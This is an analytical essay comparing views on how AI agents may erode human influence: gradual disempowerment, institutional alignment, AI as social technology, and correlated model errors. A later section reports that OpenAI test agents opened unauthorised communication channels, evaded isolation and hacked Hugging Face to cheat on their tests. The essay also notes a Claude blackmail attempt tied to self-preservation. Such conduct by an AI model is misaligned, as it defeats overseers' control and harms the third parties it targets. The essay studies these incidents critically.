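The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) is more optimistic about agents that run companies. It argues that human owners would not want an AI to spend the company's money on its own goals. This self-interest protects owners only if they can tell what the AI is doing with the money. The paper says that other kinds of disempowerment will need political remedies.

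### How much replacement does the argument need?

As long as AI needs people for some essential tasks, those people have bargaining power, and in the paper's own model their wages rise. The full argument therefore depends on AI replacing nearly all human work, including physical work, which is far from happening.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes how people could lose influence earlier. Before people compete with fully independent agents, they will compete with people who use AI. If those users adopt the AI's judgements in place of their own and still do better at work, human values can lose influence while humans keep their jobs. The study looked for signs of this in real conversations with AI and found that they became more common over time in user feedback data. People who send feedback aren't typical users, so the trend may not hold for everyone.

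Ines's case doesn't require near-complete replacement either, since she loses influence wherever an agent takes over a step at which someone might have listened to her. But this partial loss is easier to reverse, and it supports a warning about particular institutions much better than a prediction about humanity's fate. Duvenaud nevertheless estimates, without using a model, a 70 to 80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, counting other AI dangers as well. Davidson guesses, also without a model, that if developers solve alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

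### What could be measured

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of income, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, the amount AI spends without supervision, and the share of popular content that people create. For governments, they suggest measuring how complex legislation has become and whether democratic procedures still change outcomes.

Labour's share of income is the only one of these measures with a long record. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) defines it as the percentage of income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. It fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to US government figures in Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*.

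The decline in labour's share of income fits the theory, but AI probably caused little of it. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and globalisation, among other causes, and the economist Gregory Daco told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the recent gap between wages and profits mostly came before the AI boom. The measure also has faults. According to a New York Fed analysis, labour's share can fall when business shifts to industries that employ fewer people, even if no company replaces workers. ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* points out that national accounts include rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. Rental income rose 92% between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose 68%. A better indicator would count AI's share of output separately from labour and capital, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

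Figures on human review come mainly from Anthropic. In its study of agents, summarised by jc-aiwiki, a person was involved in 73% of the tool calls made through its public programming interface, and 0.8% of calls were irreversible. About half of the agent activity was software engineering, so the figures are weak evidence about planning offices or courts. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that users give it more freedom as they gain experience.

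People rarely refuse when an AI agent asks for permission. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic's finding that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, which Anthropic links to "approval fatigue". Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, but the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period. Users may have stopped paying attention, or they may have had less to correct. An organisation could test whether its reviewers are paying attention by adding known errors to the work they review and counting how many they catch.

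## The view that societies of agents can decide better

Giving each agent a human supervisor offers little protection if people approve nearly every request the agent makes. Supporters of a more hopeful view would have agents check one another too, inside institutions that include people. They also expect such mixed societies to solve problems that neither people nor single models can solve now. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*. They expect eight billion people to work with hundreds of billions of agents, and intelligence to grow "like a city". They reject the idea of a "singularity" in which one machine improves itself until it surpasses everyone.

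### Intelligence as a product of society

Evans and colleagues begin their history with primates, whose intelligence increased with the size of the social group and not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let people build on what earlier generations knew, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet. Writing, law and bureaucracy let people coordinate over periods longer than any one person's life or time in office. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy. Evans and colleagues think large language models continue this sequence because developers train them on the text that this social activity produced.

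Others had made parts of this argument before. Marvin Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind* (quoted in Ananthaswamy, 2026, *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*) explained a mind as many simple processes that are intelligent only in combination. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) argued that AI was running short of new data more than of ways to learn from it, and that interactions between agents had produced novelty throughout evolution.

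The history is good evidence that organisation increases what a group can do, but weaker evidence that organised groups make better decisions for their members. A Sumerian grain office could be very intelligent, in the sense of being able to do a lot, and still take too much grain from the farmers.

The history also doesn't show that societies of agents are the only way forward. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), an essay for Google DeepMind's in-house institute, suggests that AGI may arrive through such societies, much like the patchwork hypothesis. Two months later, the same institute published Genewein's *What comes after AGI?* (2026), which lists better coordination between agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The others are larger models with more data, new technical paradigms, and AI that improves itself. Evans and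 colleagues warn that fear of a single superintelligence produces policies against a technology that may never exist. But dropping those policies would be risky while the other three routes remain open.

### The society of thought

The main experimental support comes from reasoning models, language models trained to write out their working before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models. Another AI model then counted conversational moves in the working, such as answering one's own question or objecting to an earlier step. On the same problems, and after controlling for length, DeepSeek-R1's working was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain a question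 and answer, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. These moves were more common on harder problems.

The AI judge also sorted the working into separate "voices". In one chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptical one that rechecked assumptions. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned 82% of the text to the right speaker when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This shows that the judge can separate real speakers, but not that a model's working contains separate voices.

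The researchers also tested whether conversation causes good reasoning or only accompanies it. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, they found an internal signal that becomes active when text expresses surprise, as "Oh!" does in a conversation. They then had the model solve number puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, where a correct answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the signal raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. Weakening it had much less effect, lowering accuracy to 23.8%.

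In another experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding correct answers and proper formatting but never conversation. Accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58%. Self-questioning and disagreement became more frequent, but attempts to reconcile the disagreements barely increased.

Finally, before this training, they gave some models worked solutions written as dialogues and gave others solutions to the same problems written as monologues. After 40 training steps, a Qwen model that had seen dialogues solved 38% of the puzzles, and one that had seen monologues solved 28%. For Llama models, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. But a Qwen model that had seen neither eventually caught up with the dialogue group, so for Qwen the dialogues mainly sped up learning.

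Evans and colleagues, two of whom worked on this study, write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of models like DeepSeek-R1 on hard problems. That goes beyond the evidence, because the interventions used small models on number puzzles and on spotting false headlines, while the findings about the large models are statistical associations. Conversation in general also mattered less than the 28-point gain in accuracy from strengthening a signal for surprise suggests. Strengthening a random conversational signal improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one, so most of the gain came from something particular to surprise. With the surprise signal strengthened, the model checked its result against the target about six more times per puzzle. A person working alone who thinks "oh, wait" and redoes a sum gets a similar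 benefit. However, the researchers estimate statistically that checking and related strategies account for only about a fifth of the gain.

If one model can get the benefits of debate by itself, there is less reason to assemble many agents. This fits the earlier comparisons in which one model matched a team. The voices in a single model's reasoning all come from the same training, so they draw on the same knowledge and probably share blind spots. Kim and colleagues' results support the claim that disagreement improves reasoning, but to do better than a single model, a mixed society would still have to bring in knowledge that the model lacks.

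### Institutional alignment

Developers commonly align models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more of the kind those people prefer. Evans and colleagues liken this to a parent correcting a child and argue that it can't scale to billions of agents. At 200 billion agents, there would be 25 for every person alive. The comparison is slightly unfair, because every copy of a model inherits the same correction. But feedback on a model's answers doesn't determine what should happen when a hospital's agent and a supplier's agent disagree about who pays for a late delivery.

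Their alternative is institutional alignment, which keeps agents to human purposes through roles, rules, monitoring and sanctions as well as through training each model. They point out that human societies don't rely on everyone being virtuous. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined positions, and the trial can go ahead whoever fills them. Agents would have similar *role protocols* that set out what the holder of a role must do.

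Suppose a benefits office used this design. One agent would present the claimant's case, a second would look for weaknesses in it, and a third would decide from the file and give written reasons. A human official would hear appeals. The first agent wouldn't have to be impartial, because the second would challenge its case.

Evans and colleagues want the same principle to apply between institutions. A labour department's AI could check whether a company's hiring algorithm disadvantages some groups, and a court's AI could check whether a government agency's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Private systems would check public ones in return. Otherwise, they write, the US financial regulator would send business graduates with spreadsheets to investigate collusion between AI trading platforms. They cite James Madison's argument for the separation of powers and insist that people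 hold some of the roles.

The spreadsheet point is persuasive, since an auditor who can't follow a system can't check it. However, the courtroom comparison understates how much it matters who fills the roles. Opposing lawyers have different clients and careers, and a lawyer who lies to the court can be struck off. If copies of one model played the advocate, the opponent and the judge, the judge might miss the same things the other two missed. The same could happen if a regulator and the company it audits bought their AI from the same developer.

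Defining roles also doesn't settle who is responsible. In *Agent networks* (2026), Mark Neely, an adviser on AI governance, accepts the DeepMind Institute essay's claim that performance doesn't depend directly on who or what fills a role, but only as a claim about the quality of the output. Neely argues that a named person must still be responsible for the whole system, and that a company's board should be able to say who that is, not just who supplied the model.

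Some of the necessary institutions would write shared technical rules. *Positive Alignment* (2026) compares them to the bodies that set web standards, and gives the Linux Foundation's role in MCP and A2A as a recent example. Payment companies, for instance, might all want to keep untrusted agents off their networks. None would want a rival to own the system that decides which agents to trust, so a neutral body could run it for all of them.

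### Hopes for cheaper deliberation

CIP expects coordination to become the main obstacle to progress as intelligence gets cheaper. It argues that existing institutions reflect human limits: hierarchies spare people from thinking about everything, and voting lets them decide together without following every issue. Agents can work in parallel without tiring, so CIP wants to design new forms of coordination around them.

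CIP's argument depends on agents exchanging perfect information at scale. The bookkeeping and debate experiments showed that so far they can't. CIP itself warns that a small misunderstanding of someone's instructions could grow as agents pass work to one another. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and a million can form about 500 billion, so people could not watch every exchange.

As a safeguard, CIP would have each citizen's representative agent continually judge whether other agents are serving that person's values. The representative would have to know when to decide for the person and when to ask them. CIP would hold it to a demanding standard: people shouldn't be able to tell its choices from the ones they would have made themselves. This would be fairly easy to test for buying a car but much harder for a climate law, where people may not know what they think until they have discussed it.

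Brookings' *AI is changing the physics of collective intelligence* (2025) describes a more modest use, in which AI carries information between people, who make the decisions. The commentary distinguishes two ways of working on complex policy. Some specialists bring people together to agree who will do what, but meetings last only a few hours and may miss effects elsewhere. Others build computer models of whole economies or ecosystems, which capture those effects but contain little about what people on the ground are doing.

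In a debate about green energy, the first group might produce a story about which communities would support a plan, and the second a range of likely emissions. An official can't average the two. Brookings suggests that AI could record the discussion, put its arguments and assumptions into a structured form, and feed them into the model between sessions. The participants would then discuss new questions based on the model's results.

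Brookings calls this a hypothesis that still needs evidence. It asks when AI in the room would distract or intimidate people instead of helping them, and what would make participants confident that nobody will use the records to monitor them. People may speak less frankly when software logs who said what, and frank discussion is a large part of a meeting's purpose.

### Collective stupidity

In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, Petter Holme replies that members of a group can also make one another stupider. Holme, a network scientist who admires Evans and calls the post "friendly chatter", doubts that we can tell from human history which effect will win among agents. Perhaps collective intelligence brought humanity to its present level of knowledge, and collective stupidity now cancels out any further gain. AI trained on that knowledge would then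 reach the same limit. Holme considers this explanation no better supported than the optimistic one and suggests finding out which is true before going further.

Holme's evidence for a wall is thin. It is mainly the diminishing returns in academic science, which could equally mean that the easier discoveries have already been made. AI's growing contribution to mathematics preprints suggests that at least one field is still advancing. Holme's objection to analogies with human teams is stronger. Companies will train agents for profit, and researchers may train them to collect citations, so agents could behave less and less like people, and lessons from human teams might stop applying. Holme also distrusts promises of a breakthrough from people with a stake in it, and the *Science* essay, the reasoning study and the DeepMind Institute essay all have authors from Google.

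### What the view has to show

Agents have to differ enough to correct one another. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, notes that agreement between seemingly independent agents can be weak evidence when their errors are correlated. Frequent communication can make this worse by spreading an early mistake before any agent has looked for alternatives. Giving agents different owners isn't enough, because they can still share an instruction file, as they did on Moltbook. Törnberg suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and model families, and recording each one's judgement before it sees the others'.

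The institutions also have to work when an agent would do better by ignoring them. *Institutional AI* (2026) draws on Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries and irrigation systems. It distinguishes a norm, which describes what agents should do, from a rule, which adds a penalty. For example, a norm might be that a seller's agent shouldn't discuss prices with a competitor's, and it would become a rule if agents that did so lost access to the market. People often follow norms out of guilt or concern for their reputation, but agents may have no reliable equivalent, so the paper relies on rules.

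Penalties are harder to apply to agents than to people. A fisher who loses a licence may lose their livelihood, but the owner of a banned agent can start a copy under another name. Törnberg would therefore hold identifiable people or organisations accountable and require records of what their agents did. They would then be accountable for copies too, provided that someone can trace each agent to its operator.

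An incident in July 2026 shows why records and identifiable owners may not be enough. About 1,200 agents were taking part in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. Törnberg recounts that they found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up tasks, developed shared conventions and achieved results that isolated agents probably could not have. About 700 of them also joined an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the tests. The agents had built a working society of the kind that Evans and colleagues describe and used it to cheat on the tests, even though they all had the same, easily identified owner.

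## The view that AI is a social technology like markets and bureaucracies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compared large AI models to libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They argued that the models are not intelligent agents. James Evans, one of the four authors, later wrote about societies of billions of agents. Two of the others, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, developed the comparison with markets and bureaucracies further in *AI as Social Technology* (2026).

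### How a social technology works

A social technology is a systematic way of reorganising relations between people. Markets do this through prices. If frost ruins part of Brazil's coffee crop, the price rises and a café owner in Leeds buys less, perhaps without hearing about the frost. Government statistics and election results also reduce millions of lives or opinions to a few numbers. All these summaries are lossy, which means they leave out details that nobody can recover from them.

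Training a language model produces a lossy summary of a huge amount of text. Like a library catalogue, the model helps people find what others wrote, but it can also rearrange that material, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is therefore dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Farrell and Shalizi note that researchers with access to both the model and its training text can trace an answer to particular authors. Ordinary users lack this access, so it seems to them that they are talking only to a machine.

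### Why its holders reject the word "agent"

Farrell and colleagues expected more of an agent than the AI industry does. In their view, an intelligent agent perceives a changing world, builds new theories about it, revises them as evidence comes in and thinks up new goals. They argued that large models only generate likely sequences of words or images, and that more data and computing power would not change this.

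According to the article, people mistake models for agents partly out of habit, because storytellers have always passed on information through invented characters. The article did not rule out real artificial agents, but it described existing attempts, such as those in robotics, as far short of human abilities.

### Who gains from a simplification

If AI resembles markets and bureaucracies, its dangers may resemble theirs. Farrell and Shalizi suggest asking what information a system discards and who benefits. In nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, grain merchants used a few broad grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting every load. The owners of grain elevators, who bought from farmers, mixed poor grain with just enough good grain to qualify for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the system looked technical.

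Farrell and Shalizi expect citizens to have similar trouble with AI, since there may be no ordinary words for what a model leaves out. In the flood example, Ines at least knew that the records were missing a drain.

Their approach focuses more on the people who own and use AI than on any goals the machines might have. Farrell and colleagues worry that the few companies with large models could profit from other people's writing at the writers' expense. Governments can also use central control as a weapon. Sahay (2026), in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, recalls Farrell's work with Abraham Newman on coercion through centralised systems, such as the United States' use of the SWIFT banking network. A government that could cut off a rival country's hospitals and offices from AI models would have similar leverage.

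Ownership may also affect who studies these problems. Farrell (2026), in *How should social science think about AI?*, warns that AI companies are offering social scientists large sums while the US government cuts its funding for social science.

Some of the worst failures of government have come from bad summaries. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central government took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Farrell and Shalizi fear that AI could also hide problems from officials. Developers train Chinese models such as DeepSeek to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and a government that relied on such models might fail to notice discontent.

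Replacing a bureaucracy with AI would not remove its political conflicts. A benefits office has to be quick, cheap to run, consistent and attentive to unusual cases, and no calculation can settle how much of one to give up for another. An AI system might clear the backlog while making it harder for people with unusual cases to get a hearing.

The technology's effects will also depend on the institutions around it. Models are most accurate about situations that are common in their training data, so they could make culture more uniform. But people could also build models with different perspectives and have them debate, an idea Evans later developed. Peer review and libel law developed around print, and deposit insurance around banking, but only after long efforts by people inside and outside those industries.

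This view has the drawback of making few predictions. Farrell and Shalizi consider the consequences of AI impossible to predict and propose studying them as they happen. This is reasonable advice, but it means that few outcomes could prove them wrong. The history they recount is not reassuring either, because statistics contributed to a famine despite having no goals.

Farrell accepts this darker side of the comparison. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, he describes markets and bureaucracies as vast systems that cannot care whether they crush the powerless. This is close to the fear of gradual disempowerment. But Kulveit and colleagues think institutions have served people because they needed people, while Farrell stresses how badly institutions could treat people even when they needed them.

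### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a related view by studying how technologies spread. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. These technologies can transform a society, but people don't treat them as a separate species.

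Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* separate four stages. The first is a method, such as the language model, the second is a product, such as an AI code editor, and the third is early adoption. In the fourth, which can take decades, people adapt their lives and organisations to the technology. Farrell repeats Narayanan and Kapoor's example of air traffic control, which still uses some mid-twentieth-century technology.

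Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the latest version of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but society to change only as fast as people and organisations can. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery, but patients would still have to wait years for clinical trials. They want researchers to look for ways to make trials faster, and don't treat the slow pace of change as a reason to relax.

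To manage risk, they mainly propose resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from failures and attacks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so careful training by the leading companies can't be the only defence. A hospital, for instance, needs secure computers and working backups whichever model an attacker uses.

### Fast adoption and slower change

Software engineering is a demanding test of this view because AI is very capable at it and developers adopted AI quickly. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, which found that AI agents led to about eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that AI mostly speeds up the writing of code, while people still have to decide what to build, check it and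 take responsibility for it.

The gap between code and releases supports their claim about bottlenecks, although 30% more releases is a large change for an established industry. The evidence on jobs is also mixed. New York State's mass-layoff notices include a box for companies to tick if AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had. But Federal Reserve economists found that AI had slowed growth in the employment of software engineers by about 3 percentage points a year. If that continued for five years, there would be roughly 14% fewer of these jobs than without AI.

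Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that societies can choose, through norms and laws, to keep people accountable for what AI does. But Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026), in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, think that competition pushes organisations to use AI before they can control it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think stories about unsupervised agents deleting company databases make the news because such incidents are unusual, but they admit that good data on careless use in high-stakes work is lacking. Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests, so careless supervision may not be rare.

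### When agents escape before release

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face exposed a different weakness. Slow adoption gives society time to adapt to products in use, but the OpenAI agents involved were still in internal tests. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

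They now put more weight on AI control, meaning security measures that limit what agents can do. They say known measures would have prevented the break-in, but more capable agents will require further research. They expect extra investment in control to achieve more than extra investment in alignment, and they want the law to make AI companies liable for their agents' actions.

Kapoor and Narayanan still maintain that dangers will appear gradually. They point out that the public learned about "rogue" agents when the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. But people can only learn about incidents that the agents failed to hide, so we would see a record full of clumsy agents whether or not there were skilful ones.

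In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan adds that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. The framework therefore does not cover the event that many critics fear most. Researchers can still look for early signs of it. Kapoor and colleagues are testing whether agents can do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' first papers.

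### Storybooks that act

Farrell and Shalizi argue that AI is not an agent, so they had to explain how it can work for hours, prove theorems and break into computers. In *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, Farrell (2026) points to the "harness", the ordinary software that links a model to its tools. The harness returns each tool's result to the model, which continues its text from there, and the cycle repeats rapidly.

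Shalizi and Farrell (2026), in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, compare AI agents to the epic singers whom Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded in Yugoslavia in the 1930s. The singers put together a new version of a song at each performance from stock characters, phrases and situations, rather than memorising thousands of lines. A model has learned such patterns from mathematics and computer code as well as from stories, so an agent can assemble a proof or an attack in a similar way.

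On this account, an agent decides what to do by telling itself a story about a character such as a helpful assistant, and it can slip into a different role. One agent in the Hugging Face attack had apparently stopped after realising what it was taking part in, but it rejoined when another agent sent the message "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Anthropic traced a blackmail attempt by a version of Claude to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and reports of both incidents are now on the internet too.

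Role play is a plausible explanation for such erratic behaviour, but an agent playing a hacker can harm its victims as much as one whose actual goal is to hack.

The storybook account also conflicts somewhat with the 2025 article. An agent that runs its proof through Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, finds out whether the proof works and can try again if it doesn't. Farrell and colleagues had attributed a similar ability only to people, animals and possible future machines. Their description still fits a model on its own, but it is less accurate for the models in harnesses that companies are now deploying.

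AI also produces some things that do not come from human culture. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) gives the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo learned by playing against itself. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would make the move. AlphaGo was not a language model, but developers now train language models partly by rewarding correct answers, so these models may also find methods that nobody wrote down.

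### What depends on the name

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that misleading terms for AI misdirect public concern and derail policy. A recent example is President Trump's campaign to rename AI "super intelligence". *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position from Farrell and Shalizi's and calls language models "a new kind of social actor". But it defines an actor broadly, as any entity whose behaviour influences others in a social system, so a government department would also qualify. Both sides want social scientists to study what happens when millions of people rely on the same models. They differ mainly over whether to study the models as actors in their own right.

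Most of the practical advice still applies even if agents do act on their own. It matters who owns them, who pays for the damage they cause and what their summaries leave out. A court could hold OpenAI responsible for the break-in without deciding whether its agents had intentions.

The claim that talk of intelligent agents "distracts from the real problems" is less convincing, because an agent's owner has to know what it is likely to attempt, whatever produces its behaviour. Comparisons with markets are of limited help here. Chicago's grain grades did nothing until the elevator owners exploited them, whereas OpenAI's agents found their own way around the company's restrictions.

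## Whether many agents give independent judgements

The hope that societies of agents will decide better and the worry that AI will make culture more uniform both depend partly on whether agents judge independently. A thousand agents could make a thousand separate judgements or repeat one judgement a thousand times. Most of the agents may agree in either case, so the two can look alike from outside.

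### Why groups can beat their members

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting groups in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a vote between two answers, one of them right. If each voter is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, approaching 100%. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101.

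The theorem also implies that when each voter is wrong more often than right, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If each of 101 voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. A model can be accurate on average and still do worse than chance on particular questions, for instance when one wrong answer is especially plausible. On those questions, asking more models of the same kind makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

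Averaging more estimates of a quantity improves accuracy in a similar way. If 1,000 engineers estimate the cost of a bridge, some will guess too high and others too low. As long as their errors are independent, the typical error of the average is about 1/32 of a single engineer's. But if they all take the price of steel from the same outdated list, the resulting error stays in the average however many engineers there are.

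### Counting independent judgements

A formula from survey statistics converts a group of similar judges into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose that each of *n* agents makes errors with variance σ², and that the errors of any two agents have correlation *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the sum of their errors includes *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r*σ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

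σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

The average of *k* independent judgements has variance σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the effective number of independent judgements:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies this derivation to repeated answers from a language model. Survey researchers developed the formula because ten people from one household reveal less about a town than ten people from different streets.

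| Number of agents | Effective number at *r* = 0.05 | Effective number at *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 3.3 |

Even a weak correlation removes most of the benefit of a large group, so lowering the correlation helps far more than adding agents. As the number of agents *n* grows, the effective number of independent agents approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, a million agents are worth no more than three or four independent ones.

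The formula leaves out bias that is the same in every case, because correlation measures whether agents go wrong on the same cases. If every copy of a chatbot overestimates every repair bill by 10%, their average estimate is also 10% too high, whatever the value of *r*.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models. It used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and examined the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between accurate models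 from different companies. The problem may therefore get worse as models improve, because better models make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 examples that 100 people had also labelled. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimated that the majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

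Unanimity was also much weaker evidence of correctness than it appeared. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The errors overlap partly because some examples are harder for everyone, but in Kohli's three sets of language examples, difficulty explained at most about a third of the shortfall.

Groups of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same material. This comparison favours people, because Kohli used the human majority as the correct answer, so a misconception that most people shared would not count as an error. Kohli also simulated the human groups by drawing labels at random. A fairer test would use questions whose answers don't depend on human opinion.

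Larger and different panels give similar results. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models provided only about 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on the same kind of task. The same models were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people when the aim was to reproduce the range of human opinions rather than choose one right answer. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models sorting software packages were worth about 1.6 independent evaluators.

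A majority vote can be less accurate than one of the models voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but counting votes could not identify which one.

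Average correlation can also understate the risk that every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of a set of maths problems. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. No vote among these models could have scored above 94.8%, because none of them answered the other problems correctly. The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, so a few mistakes in the answer key would change it noticeably.

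### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Many requests to AI have no right answer, and for these the concern is that responses will be similar rather than wrong. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses per request from each model. Another program scored how similar the responses were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

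*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the measurement but weakened its interpretation. Across 15 newer models, the average similarity within a model was 0.805. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with those for pairs of responses to unrelated requests, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Responses to the same request overall exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as those pairs did, so some of the effect remains.

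The models still look unoriginal in the re-test. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of metaphors, time as a river and time as a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues sorted time metaphors that Jiang and colleagues had collected, they found the river in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%. Neither study reliably compares the models with people, who have likened time to a river since antiquity. Wenger and Kenett, whom Kim, Garg and colleagues cite, did compare models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did.

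Asking a model to write as a poet who avoids clichés made its responses more varied by the same kind of measure, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. A lack of distinct ideas would matter more if AI systems were proposing scientific hypotheses or trading shares than if they were writing greeting cards.

### When every employer uses a similar model

Algorithmic monoculture arises when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. An applicant rejected by one company's faulty hiring tool misses out on one job, but if every company uses that tool, the applicant may be unable to get an interview anywhere.

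Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Each company interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. When 20 companies each used a different language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the companies had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Part of that gap is reasonable, since some applicants were poor matches for the job.

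Monoculture also helped some applicants. When companies used the same model, strong candidates received several offers to choose from, so the people who found work got jobs they liked better. Employers did best when each used one of the latest models. Those models made more similar errors than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. An employer therefore has little reason of its own to choose an unusual model, although applicants as a group might benefit if some employers did.

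### Agents that learn from one another

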